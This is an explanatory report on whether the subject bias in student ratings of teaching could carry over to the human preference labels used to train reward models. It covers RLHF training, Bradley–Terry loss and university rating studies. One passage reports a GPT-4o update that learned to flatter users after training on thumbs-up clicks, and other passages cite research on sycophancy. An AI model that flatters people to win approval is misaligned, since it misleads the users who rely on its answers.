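# Does the subject bias in student ratings of teaching carry over to the human preference labels that train reward models?

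## What are student ratings and preference labels, and what would it mean for a bias to carry over?

A student evaluation of teaching is an end-of-course questionnaire in which students score a course and its teacher. A preference label is a human judgement of an answer from a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots. Developers use these labels as training data. Both evaluations and labels assign a number to something whose quality is hard to measure directly, and those numbers affect teachers' careers and how chatbots behave.

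Students tend to score courses in some subjects, especially quantitative ones, lower than courses in others, and part of that gap seems to have little to do with the teaching. If the people who judge chatbots' answers on the same subjects mark mathematics down the way students do, models trained on their judgments might learn the same bias.

### How universities collect and use student ratings

Students usually fill in the form anonymously, on paper or online, during the last week or two of term. Most items ask them to rate things like clarity, organisation, fairness of grading and the teacher overall on a scale, often from 1 to 5. The university averages the replies to each item for each class, and a department head can then compare each class's average with the department's. Some students never reply, so the class average describes only those who did.

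According to the American Sociological Association's *Statement on Student Evaluations of Teaching* (2019), student evaluations are the most common way North American universities judge teaching when they decide on hiring, tenure, promotion, contract renewal and merit raises. William Becker and Michael Watts surveyed economics departments in 1999 and found that student evaluations were by far the most widely used measure of undergraduate teaching, and often the only one. Watts, Becker and a third co-author ran a second national survey in 2011 to see whether this had changed, and included questions about how departments use the results in decisions about promotion and salaries.

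Since June 2025, the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3345.452* has required state universities and colleges to review their full-time faculty every year, with student evaluations counting for at least 25 per cent of the teaching part. Ohio State University's *Faculty Annual Review, Post-Tenure Review, and Other Policies* repeats that minimum. By contrast, a motion at Salisbury University (2025) proposed letting departments drop student evaluations from tenure and promotion files because a committee had concluded that they were biased.

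The American Sociological Association also objects that universities treat the points on the scale as if they were evenly spaced, ignore response rates and read too much into small differences. It lists subject, along with time of day, class size and whether the course is compulsory, among the influences on scores that are unrelated to effective teaching. For subject that is a strong claim, and the statement gives no figure for it. A subject might get low scores because students dislike it, or because it is harder to teach well.

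*Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching* argues that tying personnel decisions to student ratings encourages instructors to grade leniently, because many of them believe that students prefer entertaining courses with little work and high marks. Language models are similarly adjusted to suit their raters, but that adjustment is deliberate and automatic.

### How preference labels train a language model

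The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a standard training recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. The recipe begins with a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and unrelated scraps of web text. A model with the further training described below answered in two sentences.

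A user gives the model a prompt, *x*, and the model replies with an answer, *y*. Developers first train the base model on example prompts with good answers, so that it learns to reply instead of just continuing the text. They then have it answer many prompts, and people's judgements of those answers are the preference labels.

The developers use the labels to train a reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a score. The last stage is reinforcement learning, where the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

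No person judges anything in that last stage. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a reward model stands in for human raters because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent. The drawback is that a limited set of labels steers a very large number of answers, including answers on topics the raters hardly touched.

Lambert describes two large additions to human labels. Developers now get many preference judgements from other AI models, and in areas like mathematics they can often reward a model for reaching an answer that a program can check. The program's check doesn't depend on how anyone feels about mathematics, so raters' attitudes have less room to affect judgements of whether an answer is correct than judgements of, say, how well a model explains it.

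### Comparisons and single ratings

Preference labels come in two main formats.

| | Pairwise comparison | Single-answer rating |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater sees | One prompt, two answers | One prompt, one answer |
| What the rater records | Which answer is better, sometimes by how much | A number such as 1 to 5, or thumbs up or down |
| What the reward model has to match | The difference between two scores | The score itself |
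| Closest match in a university | A student who took two versions of one course and picks the better | The ordinary end-of-course form |

A rating of a single answer and a comparison of two answers can look identical because both can be recorded on a five-point scale. In Lambert's examples, a 1 on the single-answer scale means "very poor", while a 1 on the comparison scale means that answer A is much better than answer B. Trainers commonly discard how strong the preference was and keep only which answer was preferred.

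Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supporting information. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons. For example, the builders of the UltraFeedback dataset paired the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated answer to the same prompt. So what a developer does with a rating matters, as well as what the rater saw.

Single ratings are sometimes used directly in training. *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, *The RLHF Book*, describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company had trained a reward model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and that signal overpowered the main rewards. The updated model flattered people to an alarming degree.

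For comparisons, the usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Training then minimises a loss, a penalty for poor predictions:

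loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the loss unchanged. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that raters therefore do not have to be consistent in their absolute ratings.

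For single-answer ratings the simplest choice is the squared error, where *s* is the rater's score:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

Suppose three raters give an answer 2, 3 and 4. The total squared error is smallest when the reward model returns 3, their average. The model therefore learns the level of the ratings, and anything that lowers their average also lowers the reward. For yes-or-no labels, a trainer can instead use cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the label that occurred. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses a ranking version of squared error to learn from ratings, though on control tasks rather than text. In its study with eight human participants, people often gave different ratings to attempts that the task's own reward function scored about the same. The paper interprets this as genuine preference that the reward function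 misses, but it could also be bias, and the ratings alone can't show which it is.

### One rating model for both fields

A single sum can describe a student's score for a course and a rater's score for an AI answer:

rating = quality + topic offset + rater severity + noise

Quality is a property of the course or answer being rated. The topic offset is a constant that raters add to every rating on a topic, regardless of quality. A prompt offset is the same kind of constant for a single prompt. Rater severity is a property of the rater, and is negative for a strict rater. Noise is whatever varies from one occasion to the next. An answer of quality 4, on a topic with an offset of −0.3, from a rater with a severity of −0.5, would get 3.2 on average.

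Sums of this kind are standard in psychometrics, the science of measuring people's abilities and judgements. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fits one, called a many-facet Rasch model, to human ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. The model starts from the quality of the summary and subtracts the severity of the rater and of the criterion, such as coherence or relevance. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the same family of models, with a severity term for each rater. Neither paper includes a term for topic, but the criterion term in the first would have the same effect, because a more severe criterion makes high scores harder to get for every summary.

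Raters can differ greatly in severity. Dexter, Vasilopoulos and Fahy (2025), in *Adjusting for Resident Rater Leniency or Severity Improves the Reliability*, analysed 3,302 evaluations in which 85 trainee doctors scored 108 of their teachers at the University of Florida. Differences between raters accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between teachers for 22 per cent. No teacher stood out from the rest on raw averages, but 24 did once the researchers adjusted for severity and used a scale better suited to the data.

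That change of scale shows a weakness in the simple sum, which ignores the limit on how high a mark can go. In 58 per cent of the Florida evaluations, every item had the top mark. Near the top of a five-point scale, a better teacher has no room to score higher, so a generous offset pushes the marks of good and excellent teachers closer together. Psychometric models avoid this by adding the effects on the log-odds of a higher mark instead of on the marks themselves. The sum above is best read in the same way, as a description of what raters lean towards before the scale limits their marks.

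A worse difficulty, which affects the whole topic, is that different causes can produce the same average ratings. Suppose statistics courses average 3.9 and history courses 4.2. The teaching may be equally good, with an offset of −0.3 for statistics. There may be no offset, and the statistics teaching may be worse. Or the students who take statistics may be harsher raters. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs evidence beyond the averages, such as an independent measure of learning or ratings of both subjects by the same people.

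The sum also leaves out topic interactions, which are topic effects that change the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose two answers have quality 4 and 3. A constant offset of −0.5 lowers their scores to 3.5 and 2.5, and the better one still leads by a full point. But if the topic is tax law and the raters cannot tell which answer is right, they might give 3.2 and 3.1, or prefer the worse answer because it sounds more confident. Adding the same constant to both scores cannot shrink or reverse the gap in this way. The university equivalent would be a subject in which students struggle to tell a good lecturer from a poor one.

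### What carrying over would require

People who judge AI answers may not share the students' tendency, because they judge under different conditions. A student has sat through a whole course, worked for it and received a grade. An annotator reads a few paragraphs, often for pay and under written instructions. A chatbot user who rates an answer thumbs up or down has usually asked the question because they wanted the answer. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

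If the raters who label preferences share students' subject bias, whether the labels record it can depend on their format. A topic offset, which shifts the ratings of all answers on a topic equally, can appear in single-answer ratings but cancels out when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. An interaction, in which the topic changes how raters judge some answers relative to others, can appear in either format.

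The remaining question is whether training passes a bias in the labels on to the reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that labels tell a reward model which answer people preferred but not why, so the model can reproduce raters' bad habits along with their good judgement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models and found that their preferences for features like jargon and vagueness differed systematically from human ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows mathematically how training can enlarge a bias in the labels. However, features like jargon and flattery can vary between the two answers being compared, while both answers share the prompt's topic, so applying these results to topic offsets would require further argument.

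For the students' bias to carry over in the full sense, all three answers must be yes. A weaker result is also possible, in which raters of AI answers have topic biases of their own. These could distort a reward model just as well, even if they don't resemble anything students do.

No published study appears to compare student raters with preference annotators directly, so any link between the two literatures rests on argument. The closest work is *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020), which treats student ratings and the peer review of scientific papers as one statistical problem. Both involve people judging someone who has just judged them, since students rate the teacher who graded them and authors rate the reviewers of their paper. Chatbots don't grade annotators, so any part of the subject gap that comes from harsh grading has no obvious counterpart in preference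 labels. A dislike of mathematics itself, however, could affect both.

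## How far do student ratings differ from subject to subject?

The rating gap between quantitative and humanities courses is mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 points on a five-point scale, depending on the university and the subjects compared. Researchers disagree about whether such gaps are negligible or a threat to careers, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure them.

### Mathematics and English at New York University

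The largest of these gaps comes from New York University, which posted its student ratings on a public website in 2008. *Student evaluations of teaching* (Uttl and Smibert, 2017) analysed 14,872 class averages from the site, based on 325,538 individual ratings, or about 22 per class. Students answered nine questions on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), covering matters such as the instructor, the organisation of the classes and the fairness of the grading. The average class scored 4.13 across the nine questions, with a standard deviation (how far classes typically lie from the average) of 0.50.

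The 1,082 English classes had an average rating of 4.29 and the 529 mathematics classes 3.68, a gap of 0.61 points. Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The standard deviation within these two subjects was about 0.47, which gives d = 1.29. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.8 or more is large.

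Universities often set a pass mark for ratings, so Uttl and Smibert also counted how many classes would fall below various marks. If the pass mark is the university's overall average, 71 per cent of English classes pass and 21 per cent of mathematics classes do. The table gives the share of classes that fail at each mark and the relative risk of failing (the mathematics share divided by the English share).

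| Pass mark | English classes failing | Mathematics classes failing | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 ("excellent") | 64.6% | 94.1% | 1.46 |
| 4.13 (overall average) | 28.7% | 78.6% | 2.74 |
| 3.63 (one standard deviation below average) | 6.9% | 42.0% | 6.05 |
| 3.50 ("very good") | 5.1% | 34.0% | 6.69 |
| 3.13 (two standard deviations below average) | 1.4% | 16.1% | 11.59 |
| 2.50 ("good") | 0.4% | 3.4% | 9.20 |

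As the pass mark falls, the relative risk mostly rises, but the gap in failures between mathematics and English shrinks. With the pass mark at the overall average, mathematics has 50 more failures per hundred classes than English. With a pass mark of 2.50, it has three more, even though the relative risk is over 9. Relative risk alone can therefore make a lenient standard look harsher on mathematics than a strict one.

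The total number of failures also depends more on the pass mark than on the subject gap. A university that fails every class rated below its average fails 43 per cent of classes. If it requires only an average rating of "good", it fails 0.7 per cent. Students at New York University were mostly satisfied with their mathematics classes, but less satisfied than with their English classes.

Uttl and Smibert conclude that people who teach quantitative courses are far more likely to miss out on tenure, promotion and merit pay. They inferred this from the pass marks, as they had no records of actual decisions. They also accept that the gap alone is not evidence of bias.

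### Why researchers disagree about the size

*Differences in Responses to the Student Instructional Report* (Centra, 2009) used ratings from 238,471 classes at many institutions. According to Uttl and Smibert, classes in natural science, mathematics, engineering and computer science scored about 0.30 standard deviations below classes in English, history and languages. Centra judged that a difference of a third of a standard deviation "does not have much practical significance".

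Beran and Violato (2005), in *Ratings of university teacher instruction*, studied more than 370,000 ratings by individual students at one university. According to Uttl and Smibert, Beran and Violato found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (d) between natural and social science, but dismissed course characteristics as unimportant because student and course characteristics together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

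Part of the difference comes from whether a researcher analyzes individual ratings or class averages. Averaging removes most of the disagreement among students in the same class. Suppose ratings within each New York class had a standard deviation of 0.9. Individual ratings in English and mathematics would then have a total standard deviation of about 1.0, and the same gap of 0.61 points would give a d of about 0.6 instead of 1.29. Both calculations are valid, but promotion committees look at class averages, so Uttl and Smibert argue that class averages are the right unit for judging effects on careers.

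That argument applies to Beran and Violato but not to Centra, who also used class averages. Centra's gap is probably smaller because he compared broad groups of subjects, whereas Uttl and Smibert's main figure is the gap between one low-scoring subject and one high-scoring subject. Ratings may also vary more among classes from many institutions than among classes from one, which would make the same gap smaller in standard deviations.

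The share of variation explained can mislead for another reason, which is that it depends on how common a subject is. If a fraction *p* of classes belongs to one group and the rest to another, the share explained by the difference between them is:

share explained = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

A third of the English and mathematics classes in New York are mathematics, and the subject explains 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. When Uttl and Smibert compared mathematics with all other classes together, the subject explained only 3 per cent, mainly because mathematics makes up under 4 per cent of the university's classes. By this formula, 3 per cent still corresponds to a d of about 0.94, or nearly half a point on the scale. A subject can therefore explain little of the total variation even when its few teachers receive much lower ratings.

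By the same formula, Beran and Violato's d of 0.6 would explain about 8 per cent of the variation in a sample split evenly between natural and social science, but they report less than 1 per cent. Either at least one of the two fields was a small part of the sample, or the regression measured something other than the simple gap between them.

Other universities report similarly low shares. *Factors Contributing to Instructor Quality Evaluations* found that student, instructor and course variables together accounted for 2.9 per cent of the variation in instructor scores at the University at Buffalo. It also warns that large samples make small effects statistically significant. A share this low is a fair reason not to expect these variables to predict a single score well, but it doesn't show how much lower any one group of teachers scores.

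A ceiling effect, the lack of room at the top of the rating scale, complicates every version of the comparison. The Rutgers University Senate's *SIRS Analysis Results* (2024) reports that answers to all ten questions bunched towards the favourable end across 133,254 student responses. In New York, the English ratings bunched near the top while the mathematics ratings roughly followed a bell curve, so the recorded gap may understate how much more students liked English. Uttl and Smibert argue that d and the share explained are both too small as a result. However, a ceiling also narrows the spread of ratings, and because d is the gap divided by that spread, it shrinks less than the gap in points does.

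Even Centra's modest gap matters once a department applies a pass mark. Suppose ratings in two fields follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 0.30 standard deviations apart, and the department sets the pass mark one standard deviation below the average of the higher-rated field. About 16 per cent of classes in that field would fail, compared with 24 per cent in the lower-rated field. Looking at several classes per teacher reduces the effect of chance, but someone who teaches only mathematics has the same disadvantage in every class.

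Uttl and Smibert's argument is stronger when ratings are used for pass-or-fail decisions. But their effect size (d = 1.29) is a poor guide to subjects in general, because it comes from two subjects with widely separated ratings at one university. For a reward model trained on ratings of single answers, the gap in points between topics would matter most, even if topic explained little of the variation in ratings.

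### Other universities and other subjects

In *Student Ratings of Teaching*, Benton and Cashin review several decades of research and report that humanities and arts courses consistently get the highest ratings, followed by social science, then mathematics and science. One of the studies they draw on, Hoyt and Lee's *Disciplinary Differences in Student Ratings* (2002), compared 28 disciplines. Benton and Cashin say nobody is sure why ratings follow this order. The possible explanations they mention include worse teaching in the lower-rated subjects and students who arrive with weak quantitative skills. If weak skills are the cause, some allowance may be needed when judging those teachers by their ratings.

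Mathematics courses may also just attract harsher raters. *Course-level factors and undergraduate engineering students’ ratings of instruction* (Klopfer, Knight and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to ruling this out. It uses 203,115 ratings from 18,900 engineering students at a large American university between 2011 and 2018, covering every subject they took. Statistics and computer science instructors got the lowest ratings, and English and general engineering instructors the highest. Since every rater had spent at least a semester in the engineering college, the low ratings for statistics can't come from humanities students forced to take it.

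Students rated teaching in the favoured subjects about 0.4 points higher on a six-point scale, in a regression that controlled for class size, course level and the student's grade. The regression did not compare the same student's ratings across subjects, so part of the gap could come from differences in which students chose which courses.

Missing replies may have made that gap look smaller than it was. Of the students who got an A, 55 per cent rated their instructor, compared with 20 per cent of those who failed. The students who failed also gave lower ratings. Mathematics courses awarded far fewer top grades than English courses, so they are probably missing more low ratings.

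The order of subjects looks less tidy in Murray, Boothby and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the personal and professional factors associated with student evaluations*. They matched 18,946 tenured and tenure-track academics at American universities with their pages on RateMyProfessor.com, where students post public reviews. Engineering had the lowest ratings after statistical adjustment for things like course difficulty, student interest and the academic's age and gender. On a five-point scale, these were the leads over engineering:

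| Field | Lead over engineering, in points |
|---|---|
| Humanities | 0.18 |
| Medical sciences | 0.11 |
| Natural sciences | 0.07 |
| Social sciences | 0.04 |

Social science, which few people think of as quantitative, was rated almost the same as engineering and slightly below natural science. Murray and colleagues suggest that such broad fields mix quantitative and non-quantitative courses. A psychology department, for instance, teaches both statistics and abnormal psychology. The ranking also depends on the adjustment for difficulty and interest, since natural science had the lowest median before it. Difficulty and interest may be part of what makes a subject unpopular, so adjusting for them removes some of the gap between subjects along with the differences between individual courses.

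All these gaps are smaller than the 0.42-point gap associated with a "chili pepper", the site's mark for an attractive teacher. The site's data are also limited because students choose whether to post, and those with strong opinions are probably the most likely to.

In *An Analysis of Winter 2024 Student Course Perceptions Survey Responses*, Buffone, Becker and Goh (2026) examined 47,737 responses about 1,398 instructors at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Their model separates an instructor's score from effects peculiar to one class, such as an uncomfortable room or an unpopular time of day. On a question about course activities, the Faculty of Science averaged 3.9 and the Faculty of Arts 4.1, a difference they call negligible. But if Waterloo's averages were spread out about as much as New York's class averages, 0.2 points would be 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than Centra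 found. Class size made a bigger difference. When asked whether a course stimulated their interest, students gave classes of 25 or fewer an average of 4.3 and classes of more than 200 an average of 3.6.

Mathematics did not get the expected low ratings at Southeastern Louisiana University. In the university's *Spring 2026 SOT Averages* (2026), mathematics was within 0.05 points of the university average on six questions about things like grading, organisation and clarity, and slightly above it on two of them. Computer science was between 0.20 and 0.31 points below the average. A few teachers can shift a department's average in a single term, so this is weak evidence about mathematics in general, but it does show that the subject is not rated low everywhere.

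Some differences between fields seem to hold across campuses. *Institutional Versus Academic Discipline Measures of Student Experience* (Chatman, 2007) used nearly 60,000 responses to a survey of University of California undergraduates and found that their experience differed more between majors on the same campus than between campuses for the same major. The survey asked about academic experience as a whole, so it supports the idea that disciplines matter but doesn't show how students would rate a particular course.

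### Programming and process courses in one Finnish degree

Ratings also differ by subject within a single degree, and these differences need not follow the divide between quantitative and other courses. Knutas, Hynninen and Hujala (2021), in *To get good student ratings should you only teach programming courses?*, analysed 1,295 evaluations of 22 courses in a software engineering programme at a Finnish university between 2017 and 2020. Some courses ran in more than one year, so the data covered 46 course runs, each with at least ten replies.

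Knutas and colleagues combined two questions, about the course and its teaching methods, into a score for "learning experience" from 1 to 5. Students were judging how well the course had helped them learn, not rating the lecturer as a person. The average score depended on the type of course:

| Type of course | Course runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and software construction, including testing and maintenance | 27 | 3.63 |
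| Process, models and methods, including design and requirements | 10 | 3.08 |
| Professional practice, including economics and management | 9 | 3.27 |

Knutas and colleagues had expected programming to come first because students in this field tend to see it as the core of the subject and to value design and process less.

To test the gap, they used a multilevel model. An ordinary regression treats every questionnaire as a separate piece of evidence, but students in one course run share a lecturer, a timetable and an exam. If 50 students all dislike a badly organised run, their low scores tell a researcher about one bad run, not about 50 independent failures. A multilevel model deals with this by giving each run its own effect, which all its students share:

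score = baseline + motivation + workload + workload² + course type + run effect + student effect

The squared term lets the score peak at a moderate workload. The model also lets the effect of workload differ from run to run. Each extra point of motivation went with a score 0.525 points higher.

The raw gap between programming and process courses was 0.55 points. When the model compared students with the same motivation and workload, the gap was 0.35. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about 0.06 to 0.65, so the data are compatible with a very small gap or a large one. Professional practice courses scored 0.165 points below programming, a difference that Knutas and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

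As in the earlier dispute over units, the gap of 0.35 looks larger or smaller depending on what it is compared with. The model's run effects have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the gap is roughly as large as the typical difference between one run and the average for its type. It looks modest compared with the spread of individual students' scores, which had a standard deviation of 1.13.

One preliminary result counts somewhat against a topic effect. Knutas and colleagues first tried a third level in their model, which grouped runs of the same course, but dropped it because it accounted for only 0.86 per cent of the variation. A course keeps its topic from year to year, so a lasting topic effect should appear at that level, unless the preliminary model had already taken course type into account. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 22 courses.

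Knutas and colleagues do not think the process courses scored lower because they had worse lecturers. The department was small, many lecturers taught more than one type of course, and some swapped courses during the three years. If the same people taught both types, differences in their ability should partly even out. The argument is reasonable, but the model has no term for the lecturer, and with ten runs of process courses, one or two weak teachers could still account for much of the gap. The model also leaves out teaching language and course size because both were too closely tied to course type. The lower scores could therefore reflect either of these instead of the topic.

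Marsh (1984), in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching*, concluded that a class's average rating depends mainly on who teaches the course and much less on which course it is. Benton and Cashin report that in his analysis of 1,364 classes, ratings of the same instructor in two different courses had a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation for two different instructors teaching the same course was 0.14.

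The comparison somewhat overstates the instructor's effect, because most people teach within one subject, so any subject penalty affects all their courses. Still, the correlation of 0.14 suggests that the course, including its subject, accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in class averages. Courses would then typically differ by about 0.19 points on New York's scale. This is consistent with the gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 points that several universities report, and even with a larger gap for an unusually unpopular subject.

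The clearest test would compare the same lecturer's ratings in process and programming courses. Knutas and colleagues' data include lecturers who taught both, so adding a term for each lecturer to their model could show whether the same person gets lower ratings for teaching process than programming.

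## Do difficulty, interest and expectations explain the gap in student ratings?

A gap between subjects counts as bias only if something about a subject lowers its ratings without making the teaching worse. Benton and Cashin quote Marsh's definition, in which a characteristic of the student, teacher or course is a bias if it affects ratings but "is unrelated to any criteria of good teaching". Some writers prefer a broader definition that covers anything the teacher can't control.

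Whether interest counts as a bias depends on the definition. Students who already like a subject tend to learn more and to rate their teacher higher. Marsh doesn't call this a bias, because the higher ratings go with more learning. Under the broader definition it is a bias, because the students' interest isn't the teacher's doing. So a rating can accurately reflect how much a class learned and still be an unfair measure of its teacher. Benton and Cashin avoid the word "bias" and ask whether a university should adjust for a factor when it judges a teacher. They think it should adjust for interest.

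Each explanation for the subject gap makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Weaker teaching in some fields | The same teachers get low ratings from every kind of student, and their students learn less |
| Harder content or more work | The gap shrinks between courses of equal difficulty |
| Lower expected grades | The gap shrinks between students who expect the same grade |
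| Low interest beforehand | The gap shrinks between students who were equally keen before the course |
| Compulsory enrolment | Compulsory courses in other subjects get equally low ratings |
| Larger classes | The gap shrinks between classes of the same size |

The explanations also overlap. A student who has to take statistics may have little interest in it, do less work, find it harder and expect a lower grade. Adjusting for one of these therefore removes part of the effect of the others.

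### Are teachers of quantitative courses worse?

William Cashin suggested in 1990 that some low-rated fields may have weaker teachers. A university that wants an outstanding computer scientist, accountant or engineer has to compete with industry salaries, while an outstanding English teacher costs much less. If he was right, the low ratings are at least partly deserved.

*Spain is not different* (Arroyo-Barrigüete, Obregón and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with ratings from the school of business and law at Comillas, a private university in Madrid. The data covered the four academic years between 2016 and 2020, with 80,667 undergraduate ratings of 2,885 classes and 16,083 master's ratings of 871 classes. Students rated teachers from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each class. Quantitative courses were those with a lot of mathematics, statistics or econometrics (statistical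 methods for economic data), and a single department taught all of them.

Undergraduates gave quantitative classes an average rating of 7.14 and all other classes 8.13. The 0.99-point gap is equivalent to about 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Based on the reported spreads, it is roughly 0.84 standard deviations of class averages, close to the gap between mathematics and all other subjects in New York. If the pass mark were 8, 73 per cent of quantitative classes would fail, compared with 34 per cent of law classes and 28 per cent of language classes.

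Among master's students the gap vanished. They gave quantitative classes 8.43 and the others 8.34, a difference that could easily be chance. The change from one level to the other varied a lot between fields:

| Field | Undergraduate average | Master's average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative methods | 7.14 | 8.43 | +1.29 |
| Economics | 7.93 | 8.77 | +0.84 |
| Marketing | 7.54 | 8.28 | +0.74 |
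| International relations | 8.07 | 8.65 | +0.58 |
| Finance | 8.09 | 8.49 | +0.40 |
| Management | 7.94 | 8.09 | +0.15 |
| General courses | 8.15 | 8.09 | −0.06 |
| Law | 8.22 | 8.16 | −0.06 |

The master's classes might have had better teachers, so Arroyo-Barrigüete and colleagues looked at the eleven people who taught quantitative courses at both levels. All eleven got higher ratings from master's students, by between 3.6 and 57.7 per cent. If the level made no difference, this would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 times. The researchers conclude that poor teaching does not explain the low undergraduate ratings, because poor teachers would get low ratings from master's students too.

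The reported average increase of 1.4 points for these teachers overstates how much higher master's students rated the same teacher. It compares 112 undergraduate classes with 65 master's classes, and the teachers with better undergraduate ratings taught more of the master's classes. For example, one teacher with an undergraduate average of 6.91 taught 19 undergraduate classes and only one master's class. If all eleven teachers had received their undergraduate ratings in their master's classes too, the master's classes would still have averaged 7.69, compared with 7.11 for the undergraduate classes. So about 0.6 of the 1.4 points comes from who taught which classes, and about 0.85 from higher ratings for the same teachers. The median increase per teacher was 0.76 points.

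That is still a large change. The eleven also seem typical of their department, since their undergraduate classes received almost the same ratings as their colleagues' (7.11 and about 7.18).

Class size is an obvious alternative explanation. Quantitative classes averaged 55 students at undergraduate level but only 22 at master's level, and small classes tend to get slightly better ratings. However, law classes also went from 55 students to 23, and their ratings did not rise. Arroyo-Barrigüete and colleagues cite law, management and general courses as evidence that neither class size nor extra effort by teachers can explain the change. They don't discuss economics and marketing, where ratings rose by more than 0.7 points. Something about master's teaching seems to have raised ratings in several fields, though most in quantitative methods. Law may also be an imperfect comparison, because *Student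 Ratings of Instruction* found that the effects of class size and course level can depend on the academic field.

Compulsory enrolment can't explain the undergraduate gap by itself either. About 92 per cent of the undergraduate classes were compulsory, so most of the better-rated classes in other fields were too. Compulsion combined with low interest is a more plausible explanation. Business students have to take mathematics whether or not they like it, while master's students can choose a programme without it. Arroyo-Barrigüete and colleagues favour this explanation, and add that master's students may expect quantitative skills to be more useful because they are closer to looking for a job.

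Difficulty is harder to rule out, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for it or for workload. In an earlier study at the same school, they adjusted for grades, workload and other factors and still found a significant difference between subject areas. Difficulty is therefore less likely to explain the whole undergraduate gap. The earlier result doesn't explain why the gap disappeared at master's level, where students, class sizes, course content and grades all differed.

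The results are strong evidence against the idea that these teachers teach all students badly, but weaker evidence that undergraduates got equally good teaching in every subject. A teacher may explain advanced statistics well to keen graduates and introductory algebra badly to first-year students who don't want to take it. Arroyo-Barrigüete and colleagues call the undergraduate gap a bias whether it comes from difficulty, workload or dislike of mathematics. This usage fits the broad definition of bias better than Marsh's.

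They also warn that Cashin's explanation could become true. In Spain, a new lecturer with a doctorate earns 25,000 to 28,000 euros a year, about what a science graduate can earn in industry straight after a first degree. If low ratings also make promotion less likely, good quantitative teachers have another reason to leave.

### How much does interest matter?

Uttl, White and Morin (2013), in *The Numbers Tell It All*, asked 340 introductory psychology students at Mount Royal University in Calgary to read descriptions of 44 psychology courses and rate their interest in each from 1 to 5, regardless of whether their degree required it. The students had not yet taken any of the quantitative courses, so the teaching in those courses could not have changed their answers, as it could have in earlier studies that asked about interest at the end of a course.

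Students were least interested in statistics. Psychology majors' average interest in the three statistics courses was 5.91 standard deviations below their interest in courses with little or no quantitative content, and the difference for other students was 5.51. For research methods courses, the difference was about 3 standard deviations. Fewer than 10 of the 340 students were "very interested" in any of the statistics courses, while 159 were very interested in a course on abnormal behaviour.

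A gap of nearly 6 standard deviations is possible on a five-point scale because the standard deviation here measures how much the average scores of the non-quantitative courses differ from each other, not how much individual students' scores differ. Suppose those course averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, individual students' scores have one of 1.2, and statistics is 1.8 points less popular. The gap is then 6 standard deviations by the first measure and 1.5 by the second. Both are large, but only the second shows how much students' opinions of statistics overlap with their opinions of other courses.

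A course on the history of psychological thought also got a low score despite having little or no quantitative content, so quantitative content wasn't the only thing that put students off. Women were less interested than men in statistics, but the two groups were about equally interested in the non-quantitative courses. Since 78 per cent of the participants were women, the gap might be smaller in a field with more men.

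The students did not rate any teaching, so the study can't show how much of the ratings gap comes from interest. Data from the IDEA Center, a non-profit that sells rating forms to universities, give a rough idea. Its form includes the statement "I really wanted to take this course regardless of who taught it". According to Benton and Cashin, agreement with this statement correlated at 0.22 with ratings of the teacher and 0.50 with ratings of the course.

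If students in quantitative classes were 2 standard deviations less interested in their subject than students in other classes, those correlations would predict a gap of 0.44 standard deviations in ratings of the teacher and 1.0 in ratings of the course. Interest could then explain all of the 0.30 gap that Centra found between broad groups of subjects, but only about half of the 0.84 gap at Comillas, where students rated the teacher. The figure of 2 is a guess, and a correlation may overstate the effect of interest. Still, the wording of a form probably matters, because students' feelings about the subject seem to affect their ratings of the course more than their ratings of the teacher.

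IDEA asks students about their motivation on the rating form, at or near the end of the course. Adjusting for motivation is risky because good teaching can increase it by then. Hoyt and Lee count feeling more positive about the field as one of the outcomes the form measures. Suppose statistics and history students start equally motivated, but poor teaching leaves the statistics students 1 point less motivated by the end. If each point of motivation adds 0.5 to a rating, comparing equally motivated students removes 0.5 points from the rating gap, even though teaching caused the whole gap.

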